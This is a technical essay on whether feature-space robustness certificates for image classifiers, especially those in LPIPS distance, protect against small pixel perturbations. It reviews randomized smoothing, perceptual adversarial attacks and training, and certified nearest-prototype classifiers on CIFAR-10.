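# Adversarial sensitivity of perceptual features and what it means for semantic robustness certificates

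## What a certificate in feature space promises

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input in a stated set around a given input. For image classifiers, the set is usually a ball in pixel space, which contains all images whose pixel values differ from the original's by less than some amount. A feature-space certificate instead uses a ball in feature space, which contains every image whose features lie within a certain distance of the original's. The features are a vector of numbers that the classifier first computes from the image, using a neural network, or part of one, called a feature extractor (or encoder).

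Researchers became interested in feature space because distances there agree with human judgments of similarity better than pixel distances do. They hope that a ball in feature space around the original image contains the images that look like it and excludes those that do not. Whether the ball also contains the images that differ from the original by a tiny pixel change depends on how far such a change can move the features.

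### Perturbations, attacks and proofs

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test classifiers. At the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, an ImageNet photograph labelled "goldfinch" is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those numbers that an attacker chooses to alter a model's output as much as possible. Its l2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, and its l-infinity size is the largest change to any single number.

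Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of l2 size 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. On large images, a perturbation's l2 size can be much larger than its l-infinity size. Shifting every value in the goldfinch photograph by 8 levels gives an l-infinity size of only 8/255 but an l2 size of about 12.

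Suppose a classifier labels the goldfinch correctly, and someone wants to know whether any perturbation of l2 size below 0.5 can fool it. An attack searches for such a perturbation. Finding one proves that the classifier can be fooled, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it can't, since a better search might succeed. Cohen and colleagues recount that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked good against earlier ones. A certificate proves that no perturbation below that size can fool the classifier. The certified radius is the largest distance for which the proof holds.

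The same asymmetry holds for a whole test set. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) defines a classifier's robust risk as the probability that a randomly drawn input has a point within distance ε that the classifier gets wrong. The true robust accuracy is one minus this risk, and nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate at the given radius, is a lower bound on it. Empirical robust accuracy, the share that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack, is an upper bound.

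The lower and upper bounds on a model's robust accuracy can be far apart. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) compares several certified models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at an l2 radius of 1.58. One neural network had a certified accuracy of 62.8% and an empirical accuracy of 81.9%, so its true robust accuracy lies somewhere in that 19-point range. A low certified accuracy may also come from a weak proof. For a classifier that labels each digit by its nearest stored prototype, an earlier proof technique had certified 34.4% of the test set at that radius. Voráček and Hein calculated that the same classifier's exact robust accuracy was 67.1%.

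### The radius from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify a large network without any knowledge of the network's insides. Other researchers had already proposed the method and proved smaller radii for it; Cohen and colleagues proved the largest radius that Gaussian noise can support. Start with any base classifier. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image, ask the base classifier for a label, and repeat many times. The smoothed classifier returns the label that comes up most often. If the top label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within the l2 radius

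$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice Cohen and colleagues bound $p_B$ by $1-p_A$, and the radius simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With σ = 0.5 and a top-label probability of 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst base classifier that fits the observed probability. Among all classifiers that return "goldfinch" on 90% of the noisy copies, the one whose goldfinch probability falls fastest as the image moves in a given direction has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to that direction, 1.28σ away. As long as the image moves less than 1.28σ, more than half the noisy copies stay on the goldfinch side. Every other base classifier with the same 90% does at least as well. Because this worst-case classifier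 could exist, the probability alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

The method has two drawbacks. The probability has to be estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed an error rate of 0.1%. The radii are also modest. Their smoothed ImageNet classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

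### Why pixel distance was not enough

A pixel ball is a poor approximation of the set of images that look the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares two edits of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, each with an l2 size of 19. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, while the other adds random noise that leaves the goldfinch in place. No l2 threshold can separate the two edited images, because they are equally far from the original.

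Ordinary image changes also show the mismatch. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which can produce a large pixel distance though people hardly notice it. Blurring causes a small l2 change but a large perceptual one. Closeness in pixels is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for perceptual similarity, as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) puts it.

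Certified radii on ImageNet are small. A ball of radius 3.0 excludes the pineapple, which is an edit of size 19, but it also excludes the rotated goldfinch, the recoloured one and the one under different light, and an attacker can use any of these. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) attacked classifiers for a 100-class subset of ImageNet with five kinds of perturbation (l-infinity, l2, JPEG-based, spatial and recolouring) and counted an image as a success only if the classifier withstood all five. Accuracy was 0.5% for a classifier trained on l-infinity attacks, 12.3% for one trained on l2 attacks, and 32.5% for one trained on perturbations bounded by a perceptual metric, which had seen none of the five attacks in training. These figures are empirical and so upper bounds, but their ordering was a good reason to define robustness by perceptual distance.

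A perceptual metric is a distance between images that is computed from features and meant to agree with human judgments. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). Zhang's team collected 484,000 human judgments, most of them from a two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) test, in which a person sees a small image patch and two distorted versions of it and picks the version closer to the original. A metric's 2AFC score is its rate of agreement with these choices. Pixel l2 distance scored 63.2%, while distances between the activations of three image-classification networks, without tuning, scored between 67.0% and 68.9%. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so the best network closed about half the gap between l2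 and human agreement. The distortions in the test were blur, noise, compression, warping and the artefacts of image-processing software, and did not include adversarial perturbations against the metric itself.

### The LPIPS formula

LPIPS compares two images, $x$ and $x_0$, by passing both through the same fixed network and comparing activations at several layers:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p=1}^{N_l}\sum_{c} w_{lc}^2\,\bigl(a_{lpc}(x)-a_{lpc}(x_0)\bigr)^2 .$$

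Layer $l$ outputs a grid of $N_l$ positions, and each position $p$ has a vector with one activation per channel $c$. A channel is a learned detector for a pattern, such as edges at some angle or a texture like feathers. LPIPS divides the vector at each position by its length, which gives a vector of length one with entries $a_{lpc}$. It then subtracts the other image's normalized vector at the same position and multiplies each channel of the difference by a weight $w_{lc}$. Zhang and colleagues fitted these weights, 1,472 of them for the VGG network, to the human judgments and kept the network itself fixed. The squared length of the result measures how much the two images differ at that position. The formula averages this over all positions in each layer and adds up the layer averages.

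Two details of the formula matter for certificates. As written it is a sum of squares, and its square root is an ordinary Euclidean distance. Laidlaw and colleagues use the square root and set all the weights to one. They stack the normalised activations of all layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$, with each layer divided by $\sqrt{N_l}$, so that

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2 .$$

Proof techniques for Euclidean balls then apply directly to LPIPS, and Voráček and Hein built the first LPIPS-certified classifier in this way. A radius of 0.5 on this scale equals 0.25 in the original formula, which squares the distance. For the five layers of AlexNet, an early image network whose activations are never negative, the distance between two images is at most √10, or about 3.2.

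The feature vector at each position is also divided by its length, which discards how strongly the position activates and keeps only the mix of channels. This makes the features sensitive where activations are weak. If the vector at some position has length 0.01, normalising it magnifies a small perpendicular change a hundredfold.

LPIPS is no longer the metric that agrees best with people. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamSim as taking the cosine distance between the joined embeddings of three larger networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) after tuning on human judgments. The reasoning about certificates is the same for either metric.

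### From a feature radius to a pixel radius

Write the classifier as a head $g$ on top of a feature extractor $f$, so that the label of an image $x$ is $g(f(x))$. A feature-space certificate of radius $r$ at $x$ is the statement

$$g(z)=g(f(x))\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z-f(x)\|_2 < r .$$

It concerns the head alone. The head is often simple enough for an exact answer: if it is linear with two classes, $r$ is the distance from $f(x)$ to a flat boundary. The extractor enters only when someone asks which images have features inside the ball. (Some points in the ball are the features of no image at all. They do no harm, but the proof has to cover them and the radius may come out smaller for it.)

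Now suppose that the goldfinch's features have a certificate of radius $r$ and the user wants a guarantee for all pixel changes of l2 size at most $e$. The certificate gives that guarantee if

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le e}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 < r ,$$

which is to say that no perturbation of size up to $e$ moves the features out of the ball. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, because the head may go on giving the same answer outside the ball. Checking it means finding the worst perturbation of a neural network's input, the same hard problem that certificates were supposed to solve, with the extractor now in the place of the classifier.

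The usual way to convert a feature-space radius $r$ into a pixel radius is to use a Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which $f$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. If $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le L\|\delta\|_2$ for every $\delta$, then any perturbation shorter than $r/L$ moves the features by less than $r$, so the pixel radius is at least $r/L$.

A toy extractor with two "pixels" shows how the numbers behave. Let

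$$f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1,\ 20x_2)$$

and let the sign of the second feature decide the class. The image $x=(1,\,0.02)$ has features $(1,\,0.4)$. The boundary is where the second feature is zero, so the feature radius is 0.4. But lowering $x_2$ by 0.02 is enough to reach the boundary, and the pixel radius is 0.02. Here $L=20$, and $r/L = 0.4/20$ gives exactly that.

In pixel space the certified set is an ellipse that extends 0.4 along the first pixel and 0.02 along the second. Changing $x_2$ by +0.03 moves the features by 0.6, which takes them outside the ball, but the class stays the same. Changing it by −0.03 also moves the features by 0.6, and the class flips. The certificate covers neither image, so neither result contradicts it. The feature radius of 0.4 can only be interpreted relative to the scale of $f$, since dividing both features by 20 gives an extractor with $L=1$ and reduces the radius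 to 0.02.

The same reasoning applies to a classifier with several classes. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses the margin $M$, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. If the vector of scores moves by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, the gap between two of its entries shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$, since the worst case lowers one score and raises the other equally. The label therefore cannot change under perturbations smaller than $M/(\sqrt2 L)$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with a built-in bound on $L$, concludes that a large margin is no evidence of robustness unless $L$ is known and small. A standard network can have a much larger margin at an image than a Lipschitz-bounded one and lose it within a much shorter distance. Likewise, a large feature radius is no evidence of robustness under an ordinary extractor, which has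 no known small bound on $L$.

An easy way to bound $L$ for a real extractor is to multiply the constants of its layers, but *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that the result can grow exponentially with depth. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most 2 give a bound of 1,024. A feature radius of 0.4 then guarantees a pixel radius of only 0.0004, which is equivalent to changing a single value in the image by a tenth of one brightness level. The true $L$ may be smaller, since the layers need not all stretch in the same direction, and Cohen and colleagues call such global bounds very loose for expressive networks. A tiny $r/L$ can therefore mean either that the extractor is sensitive or that the bound is poor. Attacks on the extractor can help to distinguish the two, because a perturbation of size 0.1 that moves the features by 5 proves that $L$ is at least 50. Ghazanfari and colleagues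 instead built their extractor so that $L$ is 1, which makes the feature radius itself a valid pixel radius.

### Features that move too much, and features that move too little

A feature-space certificate can be correct but still unsatisfactory for two unrelated reasons. One is excess sensitivity, where a pixel change too small to notice moves the features a long way.

The certificate remains true but does not apply to the changed image. If the goldfinch's features have a certified radius of 0.4 and an invisible perturbation moves them by 0.6, the user has no guarantee for the perturbed photograph. Voráček and Hein saw this in their own LPIPS-certified classifier, which small pixel changes could fool.

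Excess invariance is the opposite fault, in which two images that look different to people have nearly the same features. The certificate then covers a change that ought to alter the label. In the toy case, suppose the extractor is instead $(0.01x_1,\ 20x_2)$ and people see a different object when $x_1$ is −1. The images $(1,\,0.02)$ and $(-1,\,0.02)$ have features 0.02 apart, well inside the feature radius of 0.4. The pixel radius is still 0.02, so calculating $r/L$ does not reveal the fault.

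*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) reports that in real networks too, the class-specific content of almost any input can change arbitrarily while the network's activations stay the same. When two images have exactly the same features, choosing a smaller $r$ does not help, because a ball of any radius around those features contains both images.

Tramèr and colleagues showed the effect of excess invariance on a pixel-space certificate. They took an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an l-infinity radius of 0.4 and altered digits within that radius. The model's labels matched those of human labellers on 60% of the digits altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was sound, but the alterations had turned the digits into other digits, and the model kept its original labels, as the certificate guaranteed.

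A perceptual metric should make this rarer, but Tramèr and colleagues also prove a limit. A distance is aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone with such a distance could classify perfectly by storing one example per class and picking the nearest, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the classification task. A certificate requires only that no image within $r$ of the goldfinch's features has a different human label. The result concerns perfect alignment over all images, so it does not rule this out for small $r$.

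Limiting the Lipschitz constant does not help meet this requirement. An extractor that maps every image to the same vector has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and any certificate built on it covers all images, including both the goldfinch and the pineapple. Ruling out excess invariance would require a proof that the features move by at least $r$ whenever the human label changes, and that proof needs a mathematical description of when human labels change.

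## A classifier certified in LPIPS distance and broken by small pixel changes

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an image. Laidlaw and colleagues let the attacker produce any image within a given LPIPS distance of the original. They attacked classifiers under this threat model and trained others to resist the attacks, but did not prove any robustness guarantees. Voráček and Hein then built a classifier with a proof of robustness for the same threat model. It resisted LPIPS-bounded attacks much better than the trained networks did, but changes of at most 4/255 per pixel value fooled it on almost every test image. When a pixel attack fools the classifier on a certified image, it must have moved the image by at least the certified LPIPS distance, so counting these cases gives a first estimate of how sensitive LPIPS is to small pixel changes.

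### Attacks within an LPIPS ball

Ideally the threat model would contain exactly those images that people cannot tell from the original. Nobody can compute that set, so Laidlaw and colleagues replace it with a ball in LPIPS distance. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the stacked LPIPS features of an image $x$, an attack tries to solve

$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \mathcal{L}(\tilde x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\epsilon .$$

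The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, so it is positive when the classifier is wrong. The features can come from the classifier under attack or from a separate network. In their main evaluations, Laidlaw and colleagues use a separate AlexNet, whose distances agreed best with human judgments of adversarial images.

An LPIPS ball is harder to search than an l2 pixel ball, where the best small step follows the gradient of the loss. Two pixel steps of the same length but in different directions may use very different amounts of the allowed LPIPS distance, with one using most of it and the other almost none.

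The first of their two attacks, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), treats the features as linear near the current image. A small pixel change $\delta$ then moves them by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $\phi$. Among all steps with $\|J\delta\|_2\le\eta$, the one that raises the loss most is proportional to

$$(J^\top J)^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}.$$

The inverse matrix lengthens the step where the features respond weakly and shortens it where they respond strongly. For the toy extractor $(x_1,\,20x_2)$, with a loss that depends equally on both pixels, the step is 400 times as long in the first pixel as in the second. Computing the inverse for AlexNet would take too long, so PPGD approximates the step with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only multiplies the original matrix by vectors. If a step leaves the ball, PPGD projects the image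 back into it.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde x)-\lambda\max\bigl(0,\ \|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2-\epsilon\bigr).$$

The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with the distance outside it. LPA starts with $\lambda=0.01$ and runs the search five times, raising $\lambda$ tenfold whenever the image ends up outside. LPA was a stronger attack than PPGD. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet with $\epsilon=0.5$, one perceptually trained network had an accuracy of 29.2% under PPGD and 2.4% under LPA.

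Both attacks favour directions in which LPIPS distance grows slowly, because those use up little of the allowed distance. They cannot use an invisible pixel change that greatly increases LPIPS distance, so a classifier can do well under LPA and still fail under tiny pixel changes.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS matches human perception of adversarial images. Participants saw an original image and its attacked version, in either order, for one second each with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and decided whether the images were the same. They called 4.1% of identical pairs "different", compared with 11% of pairs for l-infinity attacks of size 4/255, 9% for PPGD at an LPIPS bound of 0.5, and 27% for LPA at the same bound. An LPIPS bound of 0.5 thus does not correspond to one level of visibility.

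Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the mean AlexNet LPIPS distance and the share of image pairs that people called different. But every attack was designed to fool a classifier. The researchers report no search for invisible changes with a large LPIPS distance, and their correlation is little evidence of what such a search would find.

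### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training attacks each training image as the network learns and adjusts the network to classify the attacked image correctly. Perceptual adversarial training does this with LPIPS-bounded attacks. It looks for network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \ell_\theta(\tilde x,y)\Bigr],$$

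where $\ell_\theta$ is the usual training loss for an image and its label $y$. A full LPA at every training step would be too slow. Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster version, which runs the search once, raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 along the way and skips the final projection. Some of the training images therefore lie outside the ball.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The table gives the accuracy of four ResNet-50 networks in per cent. The perceptually trained network used AlexNet LPIPS with a training bound of 1, and the LPA column uses a bound of 0.5. The "All four" column counts an image only if the network withstood all four attacks to the left of that column.

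| Training | No attack | l-infinity 8/255 | l2 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On l-infinity attacks | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| On l2 attacks | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Perceptual | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that perceptual training generalises to unseen attacks. They found the same on the ImageNet subset, although on CIFAR-10 the network loses 23 points of ordinary accuracy. Their explanation is that LPIPS assigns similar distances to different attacks of similar visibility, whereas pixel distances vary widely between them, so one LPIPS bound can cover attacks that would otherwise need several pixel bounds.

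Laidlaw and colleagues describe pixel balls as nearly contained in the set of invisible changes, and they show that on the ImageNet subset LPA could break nearly every photograph that an l2 or spatial attack could break. That comparison counts photographs, so it does not show that an LPIPS ball contains the small pixel changes. LPA may have broken the same photograph with a different change.

A measurement in the paper's appendix suggests that many pixel changes lie outside the LPIPS ball used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues generated l-infinity, l2, spatial and recolouring attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that they moved images an average AlexNet LPIPS distance of 1.13. This is above the training bound of 1 and more than twice the bound of 0.5 at which they evaluated LPA. They also trained a network with a bound of 0.7. Compared with the network trained at 1, it was less accurate on spatial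 attacks (33.2% against 64.5%) but more accurate on l-infinity attacks (35.5% against 28.7%) and l2 attacks (41.3% against 33.3%). If pixel robustness came from the LPIPS ball covering the pixel changes, a smaller ball should have made the network less robust to them.

A more likely source is the training itself, which adjusts every layer of the network, including the first, and can make the whole network less responsive to small changes inside or outside the ball. When a classifier is built on a fixed LPIPS network, training leaves the LPIPS layers unchanged.

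### Nearest prototypes in LPIPS space

Voráček and Hein's classifier stores reference points called prototypes, each with a class label, and gives an image the label of the nearest prototype. The method resembles nearest-neighbour classification, which compares an image with every training example. But the prototypes are learned during training, so the classifier needs fewer reference points and usually does better.

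The performance of such a classifier depends mostly on the distance it uses. With l2 distance between pixels, it reached only 49.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with 800 prototypes per class. Voráček and Hein switched to the version of LPIPS without learned weights, computed with AlexNet. Because this distance is Euclidean in the features $\phi(x)$, they could place the prototypes in feature space and use Euclidean geometry there. A prototype can be any point in that space, even one that doesn't match the features of any image.

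The simplest certificate for a nearest-prototype classifier uses only the triangle inequality. Suppose a photograph of a bird is at distance $a$ from the nearest "bird" prototype and at distance $b$ from the nearest prototype of any other class. If the photograph moves by at most $r$, the distance to that bird prototype rises to at most $a+r$, and the distance to every other-class prototype remains at least $b-r$. The label cannot change while $a+r<b-r$, so the photograph has a certified radius of at least

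$$\frac{b-a}{2}.$$

For example, with $a=0.6$ and $b=1.8$, the radius is 0.6. Earlier authors proved this half-margin bound for distances that come from a norm. Voráček and Hein's proof covers any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so it applies to LPIPS even without the embedding.

The half-margin bound assumes that one movement can lead straight away from the bird prototype and straight towards the other one. That is only possible if the photograph lies on the line between them. In Euclidean space the points equally far from two prototypes $w$ and $w'$ form a flat boundary, and the exact distance to it is

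$$\frac{b^2-a^2}{2\,\|w'-w\|_2}=\frac{b-a}{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{\|w'-w\|_2}.$$

The second factor is at least 1, again by the triangle inequality, and it can be large. For example, if the image is at 0 on a number line, its own prototype at 1 and the other prototype at 2, the half-margin bound is 0.5 but the boundary is at 1.5. On the MNIST digits, with l2 distance between pixels, the half-margin bound averaged 0.39, the flat-boundary bound 1.86 and the exact radius 1.99.

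With many prototypes, Voráček and Hein can take the nearest prototype of the correct class, compute the input's distance to the boundary between that prototype and each prototype of the other classes, and keep the smallest distance. This is a valid radius because the label can change only if a prototype of another class becomes nearer than the chosen one.

### A larger radius from the shape of the features

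The flat-boundary calculation allows the features to move anywhere in the space, but the features of real images occupy a small part of it. After normalisation, the feature vector at each position has a fixed length ($1/\sqrt{N_l}$ in a layer with $N_l$ positions), and in AlexNet none of its entries are negative. It therefore lies on the part of a sphere where all coordinates are zero or positive.

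Using the shape of the features can double the certified radius, as a case with one position and two channels shows. The features of every image then lie on a quarter circle of radius 1. If the bird photograph's features and a bird prototype are both at $(1,0)$, and a prototype for "aeroplane" is at $(0,0)$, the boundary is the line where the first coordinate is 0.5. The nearest point on that line is $(0.5,\,0)$, at a distance of 0.5, but this point has length 0.5, so it can't be the features of any image. The nearest point on both the line and the quarter circle is about $(0.5,\,0.87)$, at a distance of 1.

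With thousands of positions, finding the nearest allowed point exactly is difficult, because the set of allowed points is curved. A lower bound on the distance is enough for a certificate. Write $z$ for the image's features, $u$ for a possible new position and $K$ for the number of layers. In each layer the squared lengths add up to 1, so both vectors have squared length $K$ and

$$\|u-z\|_2^2=2K-2\langle u,z\rangle .$$

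The nearest allowed point is therefore the one with the largest inner product $\langle u,z\rangle$. For $u$ to be at least as close to $w'$ as to $w$, it must satisfy $\langle u,v\rangle\ge c$, with $v=w'-w$ and $c=\tfrac12(\|w'\|_2^2-\|w\|_2^2)$. For any number $\lambda\ge0$ it follows that

$$\langle u,z\rangle\ \le\ \langle u,\,z+\lambda v\rangle-\lambda c\ \le\ \sum_p r_p\,\bigl\|(z_p+\lambda v_p)^+\bigr\|_2-\lambda c .$$

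The sum runs over all positions $p$ in all layers, $r_p$ is the fixed length at that position, and the superscript plus replaces negative entries with zero. The first inequality holds because the added term $\lambda(\langle u,v\rangle-c)$ is not negative. The second uses the two facts about the shape: $u_p$ has no negative entries, and its length is exactly $r_p$. Substituting the smallest value of the right-hand side gives

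$$\|u-z\|_2\ \ge\ \sqrt{\,2K-2\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Bigl[\sum_p r_p\,\bigl\|(z_p+\lambda v_p)^+\bigr\|_2-\lambda c\Bigr]}\,.$$

In the quarter-circle example, the minimum is 0.5 at $\lambda=1$, and the bound is $\sqrt{2-1}=1$, which is the exact answer. The paper's formula has the sign of $\lambda$ reversed, which would give zero here. The search is over a single number, $\lambda$, and works by repeatedly halving an interval. Every $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early may give a smaller radius, but it will still be valid.

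Even this calculation covers far more points than images can produce. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the features of all possible images form a set of at most 3,072 dimensions inside a much larger space. The sphere and sign conditions treat each position separately. They ignore, for example, that AlexNet computes its second layer from its first, which rules out most combinations of the two. Restricting $u$ to the features of actual images would give the exact radius, but Voráček and Hein describe that as computationally intractable. The extra points leave the certificate valid and can only make its radius smaller.

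### Results on CIFAR-10

The LPIPS prototype classifier had an accuracy of 80.3% without attack, 31 points higher than its counterpart in pixel space. Its certified accuracy was 40.5%, and its accuracy under LPA was 70.3%. The true accuracy under LPIPS-bounded attacks lies between those two figures. Part of the gap may come from the points that correspond to no image, and a stronger attack might also lower the 70.3%.

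The LPIPS radius for the 40.5% is almost certainly 0.5, although the text of the paper does not state it. In the slides for their conference talk, Voráček and Hein plot certified accuracy for radii from 0 to 1 and mark the result of Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi on the same graph. That result is the 9.8% in the table above, which Laidlaw and colleagues measured at an AlexNet LPIPS bound of 0.5. The code released with their paper, *perceptual advex*, also sets the bound to 0.5 for the ImageNet subset. Comparing 40.5% with 9.8% makes sense only if both were measured at the same distance.

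At that radius, the prototype classifier's lower bound exceeds the trained network's upper bound by about 31 points. If both teams used the same AlexNet, a stronger attack could not reverse that order. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 for their perceptual training, but Voráček and Hein say only that they follow the recommendation of Zhang and colleagues.

Voráček and Hein then attacked their classifier with ordinary pixel perturbations. Its accuracy under l-infinity attacks was 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. Under l2 attacks, it was 51% at size 0.14, 29% at 0.25, 5% at 0.5 and 0% at 1. The perceptually trained ResNet-50, which was much weaker against LPA, kept 28.7% accuracy at an l-infinity size of 8/255 and 33.3% at an l2 size of 1.

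Switching to LPIPS left the prototype classifier less robust to small pixel changes than other classifiers in the same paper. The version that used pixel distance had an exact robust accuracy of 36.4% at an l2 size of 0.25. The LPIPS version had at most 29% there, though its accuracy on unperturbed images was much higher. GloRob, a neural network with a certificate for pixel changes, had a *certified* accuracy of 58.4% at an l2 size of 36/255, or about 0.14, where the LPIPS classifier had at most 51%.

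Voráček and Hein note that the generalisation reported by Laidlaw and colleagues does not hold for their classifier, and they leave open whether robustness in LPIPS distance leads to robustness against other attacks. A possible explanation is that Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual training changes how the network processes pixels, while training the prototype classifier only moves prototypes in the feature space of a fixed AlexNet. This can increase the distance between an image's features and the decision boundary, but it can't reduce how far a given pixel change moves those features.

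### From pixel attacks to movements in LPIPS

The difference between the certified and attacked accuracies shows how often a pixel change exceeds the certified radius. Voráček and Hein report both accuracies but do not calculate the difference.

Suppose a test image has a certified LPIPS radius of 0.5, which means the classifier gives the same label to every image less than 0.5 away from it. If a pixel attack finds a changed image with a different label, the attack must have moved the features by at least 0.5. This conclusion doesn't hold for a classifier without a certificate, which may change its label when the features have barely moved.

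The l-infinity attack of size 4/255 gives a lower bound on how many test images this applies to. The classifier certifies 40.5% of the test images but labels only 2% correctly after the attack. Even if all of that 2% were certified, the attack broke the other 38.5%, so for at least that share of the test images, some change of at most 4/255 per pixel value moves the features by 0.5 or more. At 8/255 the classifier labels no image correctly, and the share is the full 40.5%.

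| Pixel attack | Still correct | Minimum share moved by at least the certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity 1/255 | 49% | no conclusion |
| l-infinity 2/255 | 23% | 17.5% |
| l-infinity 4/255 | 2% | 38.5% |
| l-infinity 8/255 | 0% | 40.5% |
| l2 0.14 | 51% | no conclusion |
| l2 0.25 | 29% | 11.5% |
| l2 0.5 | 5% | 35.5% |
| l2 1 | 0% | 40.5% |

At 1/255 the subtraction is uninformative, because more images survive the attack (49%) than have a certificate (40.5%). All the certified images could be among the survivors, and this may well be close to what happened, since certified images tend to be far from the boundary. This result does not show that features move little at 1/255. Certified accuracy is higher at smaller certified radii, where the same subtraction could reveal a smaller movement, but the paper gives those values only as a curve.

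The calculation assumes that the certified and attacked accuracies refer to the same test images, which the paper does not state. The pixel results are whole percentages, so they may be rounded or come from a smaller sample. Rounding matters little, since a true value of 2.5% at 4/255 would lower the share only from 38.5% to 38%. If Voráček and Hein had attacked only 100 randomly chosen images and two had survived, the survival rate on the full test set would be below about 7% with 95% confidence, and the share would still be above 33%. The smaller entries, such as the 11.5%, would not be reliable with so few images.

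The share does not depend on the radius being exactly 0.5, because if the 40.5% were for another radius, the same images would have moved by at least that radius.

A movement of 0.5 in LPIPS distance under an l2 change of 0.25 means the features amplified the change by a factor of at least 2. This is a large effect because the LPIPS scale is much shorter than the pixel scale. On AlexNet, LPIPS distances can't exceed about 3.2, while two CIFAR-10 images can be up to 55 apart in pixel l2 distance. So a change of less than half a per cent of the possible pixel distance moves the image 16% of the way along the LPIPS scale.

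People judge such changes differently from LPIPS. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, participants noticed l-infinity changes of 4/255 in 11% of pairs and LPA changes, at a bound of 0.5, in 27%. A metric that ranked these changes as people did would usually put the 4/255 changes well inside the ball of radius 0.5. On CIFAR-10, however, at least 38.5% of images have a 4/255 change outside the LPIPS ball of that radius. The comparison is loose because the study used larger photographs and its l-infinity changes were attacks on a different classifier.

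All the shares in the table are minimums. They leave out images without a certificate, whose features may move just as far, and a stronger attack on the classifier could only raise them. They also don't measure how far beyond 0.5 the features moved, and an attacker who wants a wrong label has no reason to continue once the nearest prototype has changed. Laidlaw and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.13 on CIFAR-10, which suggests that features can move much farther, although their average also includes the spatial and recolouring attacks.

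## A subspace classifier certified in LPIPS features

A year after Voráček and Hein, Pal and colleagues certified a different kind of classifier in LPIPS features. They developed it from a theorem about when robust classifiers can exist. Their attacks changed the features directly, and they left open whether a small change to the pixels could cause a large change in them.

### Why robustness needs concentrated data

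Earlier theorists proved that every classifier has adversarial examples when data are spread widely enough through the input space, yet people still recognize photographs well after small changes. Pal and colleagues resolve this conflict by proving that a robust classifier can exist only if the data occupy a very small part of the space.

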